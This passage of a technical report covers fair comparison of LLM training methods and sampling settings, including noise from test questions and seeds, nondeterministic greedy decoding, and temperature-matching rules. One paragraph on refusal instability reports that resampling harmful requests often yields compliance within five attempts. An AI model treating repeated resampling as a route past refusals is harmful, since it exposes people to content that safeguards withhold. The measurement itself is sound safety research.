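Fine-tuning on correct answers seems to add almost nothing under greedy decoding, but it adds 9 to 12 points at T = 1. It leads the format-only model by 2 to 6 points under greedy decoding and trails it by 6 to 9 at T = 1. The format-only model comes from a single run, so fine-tuning's lead under greedy decoding is uncertain. GRPO with a reward for correctness leads under both settings, and by much more at T = 1.

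Chaudhry's result is strong evidence about one recipe on one artificial task. The fine-tuning data contained mostly easy problems, because the starting model solved those most often. Of the 7,961 correct responses to the mixed prompts, only 595 were for hard problems, where GRPO gained most. Limiting the number of responses per prompt might narrow the gap. Chaudhry also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found a similar method competitive with GRPO when it sampled new responses at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems available.

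### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues argue in *It Takes Two* (2025) that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. If they are right, a fair comparison of the two methods would mostly compare the data each is trained on.

The argument starts from GRPO's advantage. Suppose a checker awards 1 or 0, and a share p of the responses in a group is correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). Adding these up over the group, and ignoring clipping and length adjustments, gives an update of

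√(p(1−p)) · (ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻)

where ḡ⁺ is the average change to the model's weights that would make a correct response more likely, and ḡ⁻ is the same for a wrong response. DPO's update for a preference pair is w · (g⁺ − g⁻), where w is a positive weight. Both methods therefore raise the probability of better responses and lower that of worse ones in the same way. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a proof that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the two updates differ only in their positive weights.

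GRPO's weight is 0.5 when half the group is correct and 0.24 when one response in 16 is, while DPO's depends on the individual pair and on the reference model. The larger difference is that only GRPO samples its responses from the current model. Two methods with the same form of update can produce very different models if they are trained on different responses.

Wu, Ma and colleagues tested their idea by cutting GRPO's group size from 16 to 2, so that each useful group contained one right and one wrong response. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the average performance with an eighth of the sampled responses. GRPO can therefore work with pairs, but we can't conclude that DPO would do as well, because the experiment included no DPO model. Smaller groups may also reduce coverage. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, groups of two lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points and pass@32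 by 9.6 points, though that test has only 30 problems.

Other comparisons partly fit the idea that the source of the responses matters more than the loss. In Li's experiments, DPO learned from fixed pairs and scored 8.9 points below GRPO. In Spangher and colleagues' experiments, DPO collected new preferences during training and roughly matched GRPO. Xu and colleagues' code experiments fit the idea less well. They also retrained DPO on new samples from its own model, but it scored 34.2% on introductory APPS problems, below both SFT (38.6%) and PPO (44.4%). DPO refreshed its samples far less often than PPO did, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the loss.

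Learning from the current model's responses can also be a disadvantage. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares how well GRPO, SFT and DPO train a model to answer from a supplied text when the text contradicts what the model learned earlier. DPO improved the most, SFT moderately and GRPO very little, the opposite of Li's order at 1.5 billion parameters. The starting model rarely gave the answer in the text, so GRPO had few good responses to reward. DPO's preference pairs and SFT's demonstrations supplied those answers directly.

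### How well the model already fits the task

The starting model's ability can also affect broader conclusions about training. In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that random rewards improve reasoning. They used DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, and classified each combination of model and task as a strong or weak fit by the model's pass@k before training.

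| Model | Task | Fit | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation puzzles | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic puzzles | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Operation puzzles | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SynLogic puzzles | Weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

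Correct rewards helped in every row. Random rewards helped wherever the fit was strong. Where it was weak, they lowered both of Llama's scores but raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points. Training on a single example showed much the same dependence on fit, taking Qwen to between 58.7% and 65.2% on MATH-500 but to no more than 2.4% on SynLogic.

Memorised test questions could explain Qwen's results on MATH-500. They less easily explain its results on the Operation puzzles, because neither model could complete the text of those puzzles from their opening words.

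The low starting scores are a more serious problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, compared with 40.8% here. Their score is also higher than the 57.5% that the model reached here with random rewards. Much of the apparent gain from 40.8% to 57.5% may come from better formatting. If so, a strong fit partly means that the model could already solve the problems but often didn't format its answers as expected.

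The fit also affects how clearly a benchmark separates training methods. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on only its correct responses, only its incorrect ones, or both. The three versions scored 70.3%, 68.7% and 71.0% on MATH-500, and 24.8%, 1.5% and 42.6% on SynLogic. Training on only correct responses thus came within a point of training on both on MATH-500, but fell about 18 points short on SynLogic. This may partly explain why Chaudhry and Xiong's team reached different conclusions about fine-tuning on correct answers.

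## How much of a measured gap is noise?

Two studies can also disagree by chance. A score depends on which questions are in the test, which tokens are sampled and which random seed was used in training (the seed sets, for example, the order of the training data). Sampling more answers from the same checkpoint is the easiest way to reduce noise, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions or from the training run.

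### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model's score on the test differs from its score on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. With n questions and K sampled answers to each, it is

SE = √[(V_question + V_sampling/K) / n]

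V_question measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. V_sampling measures how much its answers to the same question vary between right and wrong. For right-or-wrong scoring, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. If a model with 30% accuracy answers each of AIME 2024's 30 questions once, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 percentage points. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, all of that error would come from the choice of questions.

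When answers are sampled, part of the 8.4-point standard error comes from the random choice of tokens and the rest from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared about 100,000 pairs of models and found that a simple formula for question difficulty fits many benchmarks. The formula implies that the two sources contribute equally, at 5.9 points each (standard errors combine as squares). Averaging 64 answers per question cuts the sampling part to 0.7 points but leaves the question part at 5.9, so the total only falls from 8.4 to 6.0. The 4.8-point spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured between runs of R1-Distill-1.5B reflects only the sampling part.

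Treating those 64 × 30 answers as 1,920 separate questions would give a standard error of 1.0 point, about a sixth of the correct figure. The standard error can also come out too small when related questions are counted as independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

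A claim about a training method needs another term for the variation between training seeds. Suppose a team trains R checkpoints with the same method but different seeds, and let V_training be the variance between their true scores.

| Source of noise | Standard error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | √(V_question/n) | More questions |
| Sampled tokens | √(V_sampling/(nKR)) | More samples per question, questions or training runs |
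| Training seed | √(V_training/R) | More training runs |

### Why one checkpoint can't represent a method

With one training run (R = 1), adding questions or samples does not reduce the value in the last row. Repeated evaluation measures the checkpoint from that run more precisely, but another run of the same method might have produced a better or worse one.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that accounts for how rare a correct solution is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three seeds per method and tested it on AIME problems.

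| Training seed | GRPO pass@1 | Cue-GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@256 | Cue-GRPO pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

The main experiment used seed 42, where Cue-GRPO leads by a point at pass@1. GRPO leads with the other two seeds, and the three-seed averages differ by only 0.1 points. At pass@256, Cue-GRPO leads with every seed, which is better evidence of a real difference. But GRPO's pass@256 varies by 4.5 points between seeds, so GRPO would lead if its seed-42 checkpoint were compared with Cue-GRPO's seed-7 checkpoint.

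Other reports of seed variation give smaller figures. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average over six mathematics benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points across three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports seed variation of less than 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard programming problems, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The three GRPO runs in *WinDOM* (2026) started from the same weights, and their greedy scores spanned 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests of locating items on a screen. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is an exception. Changing only the seed moved its scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

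If seeds vary with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between two single runs has a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points. Detecting a true one-point difference between methods four times out of five would take about 17 runs of each. With only three runs, the standard deviation is also poorly estimated, and its 95% interval extends from about half the measured value to six times it. Runs count as separate only if the seed controls every random part of training, which the bug in Li's software prevented.

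Even a tiny p-value can show only that two checkpoints differ, not that the training method caused the difference. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.00027 for a GRPO variant, based on 21,342 pooled answers. Those answers come from only two training seeds, and the researchers caution that two runs can't describe a distribution. On one question-answering benchmark, NQ, Wang found that models differing only in training seed were "significantly" different more often than the test's false-positive rate allows.

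### How many questions does a small gap need?

Suppose two checkpoints score about 30%, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, with the usual 5% false-positive rate. If each checkpoint answers its own set of questions once, the number of questions per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.03²

or about 3,700. The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and each 0.21 is p(1 − p) for one checkpoint.

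Pairing lowers this number. Both checkpoints answer the same questions, and the evaluator analyses the difference on each question instead of two separate averages. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is

V_A + V_B − 2Cov(A, B) + (S_A + S_B)/K

where V_A and V_B are the question variances of the two checkpoints, S_A and S_B their sampling variances, and the covariance measures how far they find the same questions hard. Pairing leaves the sampling terms alone, so it works best together with repeated sampling. The next table assumes the equal split from Wang's formula and a correlation of 0.8 between the two checkpoints' success rates on each question.

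| Answers per question | Questions needed, unpaired | Questions needed, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 550 |
| No limit | 1,800 | 370 |

Miller's own example assumes no sampling noise and also uses a 3-point gap. Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed, but mistakenly reduces the variance of the difference by a third, when a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The corrected answer is about 730 questions, compared with about 1,450 without pairing.

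The reductions are similar on real benchmarks. According to Wang, the smallest significant gap on HumanEval's 164 problems is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. Comparisons between checkpoints that share a starting model should benefit most. In one of Wang's examples, an unpaired analysis of scores on 500 software tasks found no significant difference between two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. Pairing gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive checkpoints from each run raised it to 3.5.

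Under the assumptions in the table, a paired test on 30 questions has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 10.5 points, even with unlimited samples per question. The question variance matters for claims about mathematical ability in general, but someone who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore it.

### How temperature changes the noise

Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree more, which can look like a gain in precision, but Miller advises against lowering it for this purpose. On a true/false test where the model's chance of success at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the question variance is 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every chance above a half into 1 and every chance below a half into 0, so the sampling variance disappears and the question variance rises to 1/4. The total variance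 is unchanged, but repeated sampling can no longer reduce it, whereas at T = 1 it could have removed two-thirds. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, Wang found that question noise dominated at T = 0.2 and sampling noise at T = 0.8, with similar totals.

The trade-off also differs between methods, because some checkpoints are sharper than others. In the worked example, models S and R both have a total variance of about 0.24 at T = 1, but sampling accounts for 92% of it for S and 15% for R. On 30 questions, unlimited sampling would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points for S but only to 8.3 for R. Giving both models 64 samples per question therefore doesn't make their scores equally precise.

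In safety tests, the noise on individual prompts matters as much as the average. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single run matched the majority label of the five seeds on 98.7% of prompts at T = 0, 95.1% at T = 0.3, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the single run is one of the five.

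Larsen also counted the prompts on which the five runs did not all get the same label, this time with a different judge:

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Qwen3-8B is the least consistent model at T = 0, but at T = 1 it is more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B. So a ranking by consistency depends on temperature, as a ranking by accuracy can.

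The overall refusal rate is much steadier than these figures suggest, because changes on different prompts partly cancel out. If one verdict in ten is unreliable, the average over 876 prompts still varies by only about one percentage point from run to run. The safety averages from Janiak and colleagues could therefore stay nearly level from T = 0.1 to T = 1.0 while many individual verdicts changed. Those individual verdicts matter when a user can ask again. In 69% of the cases where a model complied at least once in 20 runs, it complied often enough that an attacker could expect to succeed within five attempts.

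### Why greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable

In theory, Larsen's five runs at T = 0 should have been identical. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the same text all five times on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 17.6%.

Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same request. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He at Thinking Machines, explains that servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order of addition changes with the batch size. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

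In the essay, a large Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

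For a benchmark, the question is how far such differences move the score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They repeated this in three number formats, of which BF16 is the least precise and FP32 the most. These are the standard deviations of accuracy on AIME 2024, in points:

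| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

A spread of 9.2 points on 30 problems is as large as the spread from answering each problem correctly or incorrectly by coin toss. The two R1-Distill models reason at length and often have two nearly tied next tokens, so their runs have more chances to diverge. The score from a single greedy run of such a model in BF16, a very common format, is one draw from a wide range of possible scores.

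Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 for greedy decoding, or else sampling over many runs. With 64 sampled answers per problem, scores varied by less than a point across set-ups in every numerical format. Sampling noise alone would produce about that much variation, so rounding seems to do little more here than change which answers are drawn.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of greedy responses changed, depending on the model and benchmark. In a closer analysis of one small model, 59 of 100 responses changed, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16. But different text often leads to the same result. With Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval, only 26% of the programs matched token for token, but 98% had the same outcome when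 run. More outcomes changed on GSM8K, where 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong.

Differences between inference programs can be larger still, and re-running doesn't reveal them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran greedy decoding with the same weights, prompts and hardware in six programs. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Hugging Face Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. In each of these two programs, the score was identical across twelve repeated runs. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words by default. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

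The models ranked in the same order as with Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, a science test, where Qwen3-4B trailed R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by one question but had led it by five with Transformers. The choice of program can therefore change the order of models with close scores, and readers often can't tell which program a paper used. Pape and colleagues found that only 36% of 2,257 papers that ran open models but shared no code named the program.

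Some providers also ignore the temperature setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature for the company's reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. Researchers can therefore report T = 0 in good faith for a model that was sampling at its provider's default.

### Output limits and judges that favour length

Extra samples reduce the noise in a score, which raises it in some runs and lowers it in others, but they don't remove a bias that shifts the score in the same direction every time.

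A limit on output length penalizes models that write long answers. Suppose model A hits the limit on 5% of its answers and gets 60% of the rest right, while model B hits it on 20% and gets 65% of the rest right. If cut-off answers count as wrong, A scores 0.95 × 60%, or 57%, and B scores 0.80 × 65%, or 52%. A scores higher even though B is right more often on the answers it finishes, and taking a thousand samples per question wouldn't remove this bias. Reporting the share of cut-off answers reveals the problem, and counting them first as all wrong and then as all right gives the range of possible scores. Here A's score lies between 57% and 62% and B's between 52% and 72%, so the test doesn't settle which is better. Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO with fine-tuning passed a check of this kind.

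Accuracy on finished answers alone isn't a safe substitute, because models tend to hit the token limit more often on harder problems. The share of cut-off answers can also depend on the hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 in BF16 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and found that the length of the greedy response to the same problem varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

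On open-ended tasks, the bias can instead be towards longer responses. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time, and one model writes the longer response on 80% of prompts. That model's win rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. The 95% margin is about 7 points with 200 prompts, so the result looks like a tie, but it shrinks to 1 point with 10,000 prompts, and the model with longer responses then appears clearly better.

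A judge's preference for longer answers can distort comparisons of post-training methods because the methods affect answer length. Janiak and colleagues' DPO checkpoint wrote longer answers than their SFT and PPO checkpoints, and in the 2023 DPO experiments, one change to GPT-4's instructions about concision reversed the order of DPO and PPO. An evaluator can compare win rates on pairs of similar length, or have people judge a sample in which the lengths differ. Neither check is perfect, since the extra length sometimes comes from useful content.

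Judges also add noise. When the five greedy responses to a prompt were identical, Larsen's judge gave them mixed labels on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0. Judging each response several times would average out this inconsistency but would not remove any preference for longer responses.

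## Which settings should a fair comparison match?

More samples make a measured gap more precise, but an evaluator still has to choose a temperature for each checkpoint. That choice follows a matching rule, which sets what to hold equal when comparing two checkpoints. Most evaluators use one of five rules, and different rules can lead to different conclusions about the same two models.

The table shows all five applied to models S and R from the worked example. S ranks the correct answer first more often, while R puts nearly all its probability on its first choice, right or wrong.

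| Matching rule | Question | Settings in the example | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same temperature | Which scores higher under one fixed setting? | T = 1 for both | 41.0% | 57.8% |
| Own best | Which scores higher after tuning? | S at T = 0.3, R greedy | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Equal entropy | Do they differ in more than sharpness? | S at T = 0.4, R at T = 1 | 70.6% | 57.8% |
| Intended use | Which is better for this product? | T = 0.7 for both, the product's setting | 56.4% | 59.7% |
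| Whole curve | At which temperatures does each lead? | T from 0 to 1 | Leads below 0.65 | Leads above 0.65 |

Every row compares the same models. R wins by 16.8 points under the first rule and loses by 11 under the second, so a paper that reports only one of these rows needs to justify its choice.

### The same temperature for every checkpoint

Evaluating every method at the same temperature is simple and easy to reproduce. It also prevents researchers from helping a favourite method by searching longer for its best setting. But someone still has to choose the temperature, and in the example any value below 0.65 favours S. Researchers can guard against this by recording the temperature and their reason for choosing it before they see any results.

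Two checkpoints sampled at the same temperature can differ in randomness, because the raw scores may be far apart in one and close together in the other. At T = 1, the average entropy is 1.76 for S and 0.27 for R, and S has to run at about T = 0.4 to match R's entropy.

Whether that makes a common temperature unfair depends on what users can change. If they can't change the temperature, R's sharpness is a real advantage. If they can, a comparison at T = 1 credits R's training for sharpness that users could match in S by lowering its temperature.

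### Each checkpoint at its own best temperature

People who deploy a model can usually choose a temperature that suits it, so a checkpoint shouldn't rank lower just because the shared temperature suited another one better. For this reason, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each model.

Tuning the temperature hides how sensitive a checkpoint is to it. A checkpoint that reaches 70% only at T = 0.3 gets the same score as one that reaches 70% at every temperature, although the second is safer to use. The best temperature also depends on the measure, since pass@k often peaks at a higher temperature than pass@1.

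The larger problem is selection bias. Suppose a checkpoint's true score is 60% at each of 11 temperatures, and the evaluator measures each score independently with a standard error of 2 points. Some measurements will come out too high and some too low. The highest of the 11 will average 63.2%, so the "best temperature" looks 3.2 points better than it is. The bias grows with the number of settings:

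| Equally good settings tried | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

In practice, evaluators use the same prompts at every temperature, so the errors are partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the excess for 11 settings falls from 3.2 points to 1.4.

Trying the same number of settings for each method isn't enough to remove the bias. Suppose checkpoint A's true score is 60% at all 11 temperatures, while checkpoint B's is 60% at one and less than 50% at the other ten. If the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, A's best measured score will average 63.2% and B's about 60%, because any of A's 11 scores can be the highest, while B's highest will almost always come from the same temperature. Tuning on the test set can therefore favour checkpoints that are insensitive to temperature.

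The remedy is to choose the temperature on one set of prompts and report the score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the reported score is right on average for the chosen setting. Each method should still be tried at the same number of settings, because trying more settings also finds ones that really are better.

### Unequal tuning in the min-p paper

A dispute over min-p shows how much unequal tuning can matter. Min-p is a sampling rule that keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a better way to balance quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, and ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not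 show min-p to be better than older samplers.

In the original comparisons scored by a language model, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as sampling with temperature alone. The best of ten equally good settings beats a single one by about 1.5 standard errors by luck alone.

The paper also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07%), which gave min-p a 1.9-point lead. Comparing the higher rates (52.01% and 50.43%) reduces the lead only to 1.6 points, but comparing the lower rates (50.14% and 50.07%) nearly eliminates it. The lead therefore came from one of min-p's two settings, and the paper gave no margins of error to show whether it was more than chance.

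Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p did no better than other samplers when each sampler was tuned over the same number of settings. They ran nine models on GSM8K, in versions from before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six thresholds each for top-k, top-p and min-p. For each sampler, they then drew N settings at random and kept the best score, averaging over 150 repetitions for every N from 1 to 100.

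Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. In a second run with the standard format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models, and the other results barely changed.

The reanalysis's GSM8K results are weak evidence about creative writing. Its best scores are also all slightly too high, because the best settings were chosen using the same questions. The excess should be similar for each sampler, since the search for settings was equal.

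Human ratings from the original study are more mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues used them to compare min-p with two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only on quality at T = 3, against sampling with temperature alone.

This fits their conclusion that min-p may help at high temperatures, where all the samplers do worse than at ordinary temperatures. An evaluator who compares samplers at T = 3 could therefore fairly prefer min-p, while one who uses each sampler's best temperature could find no difference. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the reanalysis began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that selective reporting could make any sampler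 the winner.

### Equal entropy

Matching entropy helps explain why one checkpoint beats another. If the lead disappears when both are equally random, a difference in sharpness may explain it. Yue and colleagues matched entropy to test whether sharpness explained why their GRPO model had lost coverage.

Ordinary SFT can disturb the model's preferences among plausible tokens other than the one in the demonstration. SRP-SFT, a variant that Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (October 2026), adds a penalty whenever the gap between two of those other tokens becomes smaller than it was in the original model. Its closest rival, LP-SFT, is designed to keep the probabilities of the other tokens the same, so it also discourages wider gaps.

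The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method on the same data. SRP-SFT scored highest of the three, but it also had the lowest entropy, so it might have won only because its output distribution was sharper. To check, they multiplied the logits of the other two checkpoints by a constant to lower their entropy to SRP-SFT's. For LP-SFT the constant was 1.099, equivalent to sampling at T = 0.55 instead of 0.6 on MATH-500, and at 0.73 instead of 0.8 on code.

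| Checkpoint | Entropy | MATH-500 pass@1 | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.906 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary SFT, matched | 0.802 | 29.0 | 56.8 |
| LP-SFT | 0.938 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LP-SFT, matched | 0.802 | 52.0 | 67.5 |
| SRP-SFT | 0.802 | 54.6 | 69.5 |

Matching sharpness with a small reduction in temperature closed 48% of the gap between LP-SFT and SRP-SFT on MATH-500 and 45% on code. With a second training seed, it closed 53% of the code gap. Sharpness therefore accounts for about half of the gain, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain is not a by-product of a sharper distribution. Sharpness explains almost none of SRP-SFT's much larger lead over ordinary SFT.

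The control is also only approximate. The researchers measured entropy on 998 held-out conversations, before applying the test temperature, so the checkpoints may not have been equally random while solving mathematics problems. The lower temperature helped LP-SFT, so 0.6 was probably not its best setting. Tuning the temperature for each checkpoint could narrow the gap further, or widen it if SRP-SFT also improved.

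Matching entropy has a more basic problem as a way to choose a winner, because it can remove an effect that training was meant to have. A GRPO checkpoint often has lower entropy because training taught it to give correct answers more reliably. Raising its temperature to match a less certain SFT checkpoint undoes part of that improvement, and the resulting score describes a setting that nobody would choose for single answers. Lowering the SFT checkpoint's temperature instead may give a different gap between their scores. An evaluator who uses this rule should report which checkpoint's temperature they changed and what text they used to measure entropy.

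### The settings of intended use

A comparison meant to help someone choose a model for a product should use the product's own settings. For a tool that gives one answer at T = 0.7, that means pass@1 at T = 0.7. For a system that generates 64 programs and runs tests on them, it means pass@64, probably at a higher temperature. If the checkpoints will run at different temperatures in the product, the comparison can use those temperatures.

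The result may not apply to a product with other settings. It can also reflect selection bias if developers chose their recommended temperature on the same benchmark the evaluator uses.

For many hosted models, this is now the only rule available, because users can't change the temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that requests to Claude Opus 5 fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, as with Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 1.0 as the only permitted temperature. Moonshot AI doesn't let users of its hosted Kimi K2.6 change temperature or top-p.

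According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page, the settings that work differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 received an error message that only the default of 1 was available.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, the service ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. A script that sets T = 0 will therefore run without an error and return samples drawn at some other temperature, so the researcher may not notice that the setting had no effect. Google describes these settings as deprecated in its developer guide and tells users to remove them.

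If a hosted model doesn't let users set the temperature, an evaluator can't use greedy decoding, tune the temperature or plot results across temperatures. The evaluator can still report the provider's default and the date, and average over repeated samples. The same applies when a hosted model is the judge.

Other settings can play the same role as temperature. Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels, from low to max, which affect how many tokens it uses. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so two models set to "high" may do different amounts of reasoning, just as two models at T = 1 can differ in randomness. Anthropic advises customers to retest the effort levels on their own tasks instead of keeping their old setting.

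A controlled comparison of SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO is still possible. Researchers who train their own checkpoints can run them on their own computers, where every decoding setting is available.

### The whole curve over temperature

Testing every checkpoint at several temperatures gives the most information, because readers can find the setting they care about and see whether the ranking changes. It takes more compute, and it doesn't produce a single winner when different checkpoints score best at different temperatures.

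Averaging over temperatures doesn't solve that problem, because the average depends on which temperatures are included. Over T = 0, 0.5 and 1, model S averages 59.5% and model R 59.3%. Adding T = 2 changes the averages to 50.2% and 55.4%, so R leads by about 5 points because of a temperature that few people would use.

Some researchers count wins across temperatures instead. In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) compared GRPO with CD-RFT, a variant that discourages mathematics, code and logic tasks from all depending on the same internal parts of the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, once with a KL penalty and once without, and tested both pairs at four temperatures, which gives eight comparisons per type of task. The table shows how often CD-RFT scored at least as high as GRPO.

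| Task | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Code | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Logic | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In the main text, Tan and colleagues write that the order of the methods "never flips". The counts support this for pass@1 on mathematics and code, but on logic, GRPO scored higher in five of the eight pass@1 comparisons.

The counts also leave out the size of each lead. At the paper's main temperatures and without a KL penalty, CD-RFT led by 0.2 points on hard mathematics and by 2.5 on code, and each counts as one win. CD-RFT won all eight comparisons, but they all used the same four checkpoints, trained with a single seed, so they can't be treated as eight independent results. The consistency is good evidence that temperature doesn't explain CD-RFT's lead on code, but much weaker evidence that another training run would produce the same lead.

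*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes the full grid of results for a different GRPO variant, which ranks the responses in each group by reward and ignores how far apart the rewards are. A GPT-5 judge compared GOPO with GRPO at eight points in training and at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GOPO won more than half the comparisons for Reddit summaries at all 24 combinations of training point and temperature. For general dialogues, it did so at 17 combinations, tied at two and lost at five.

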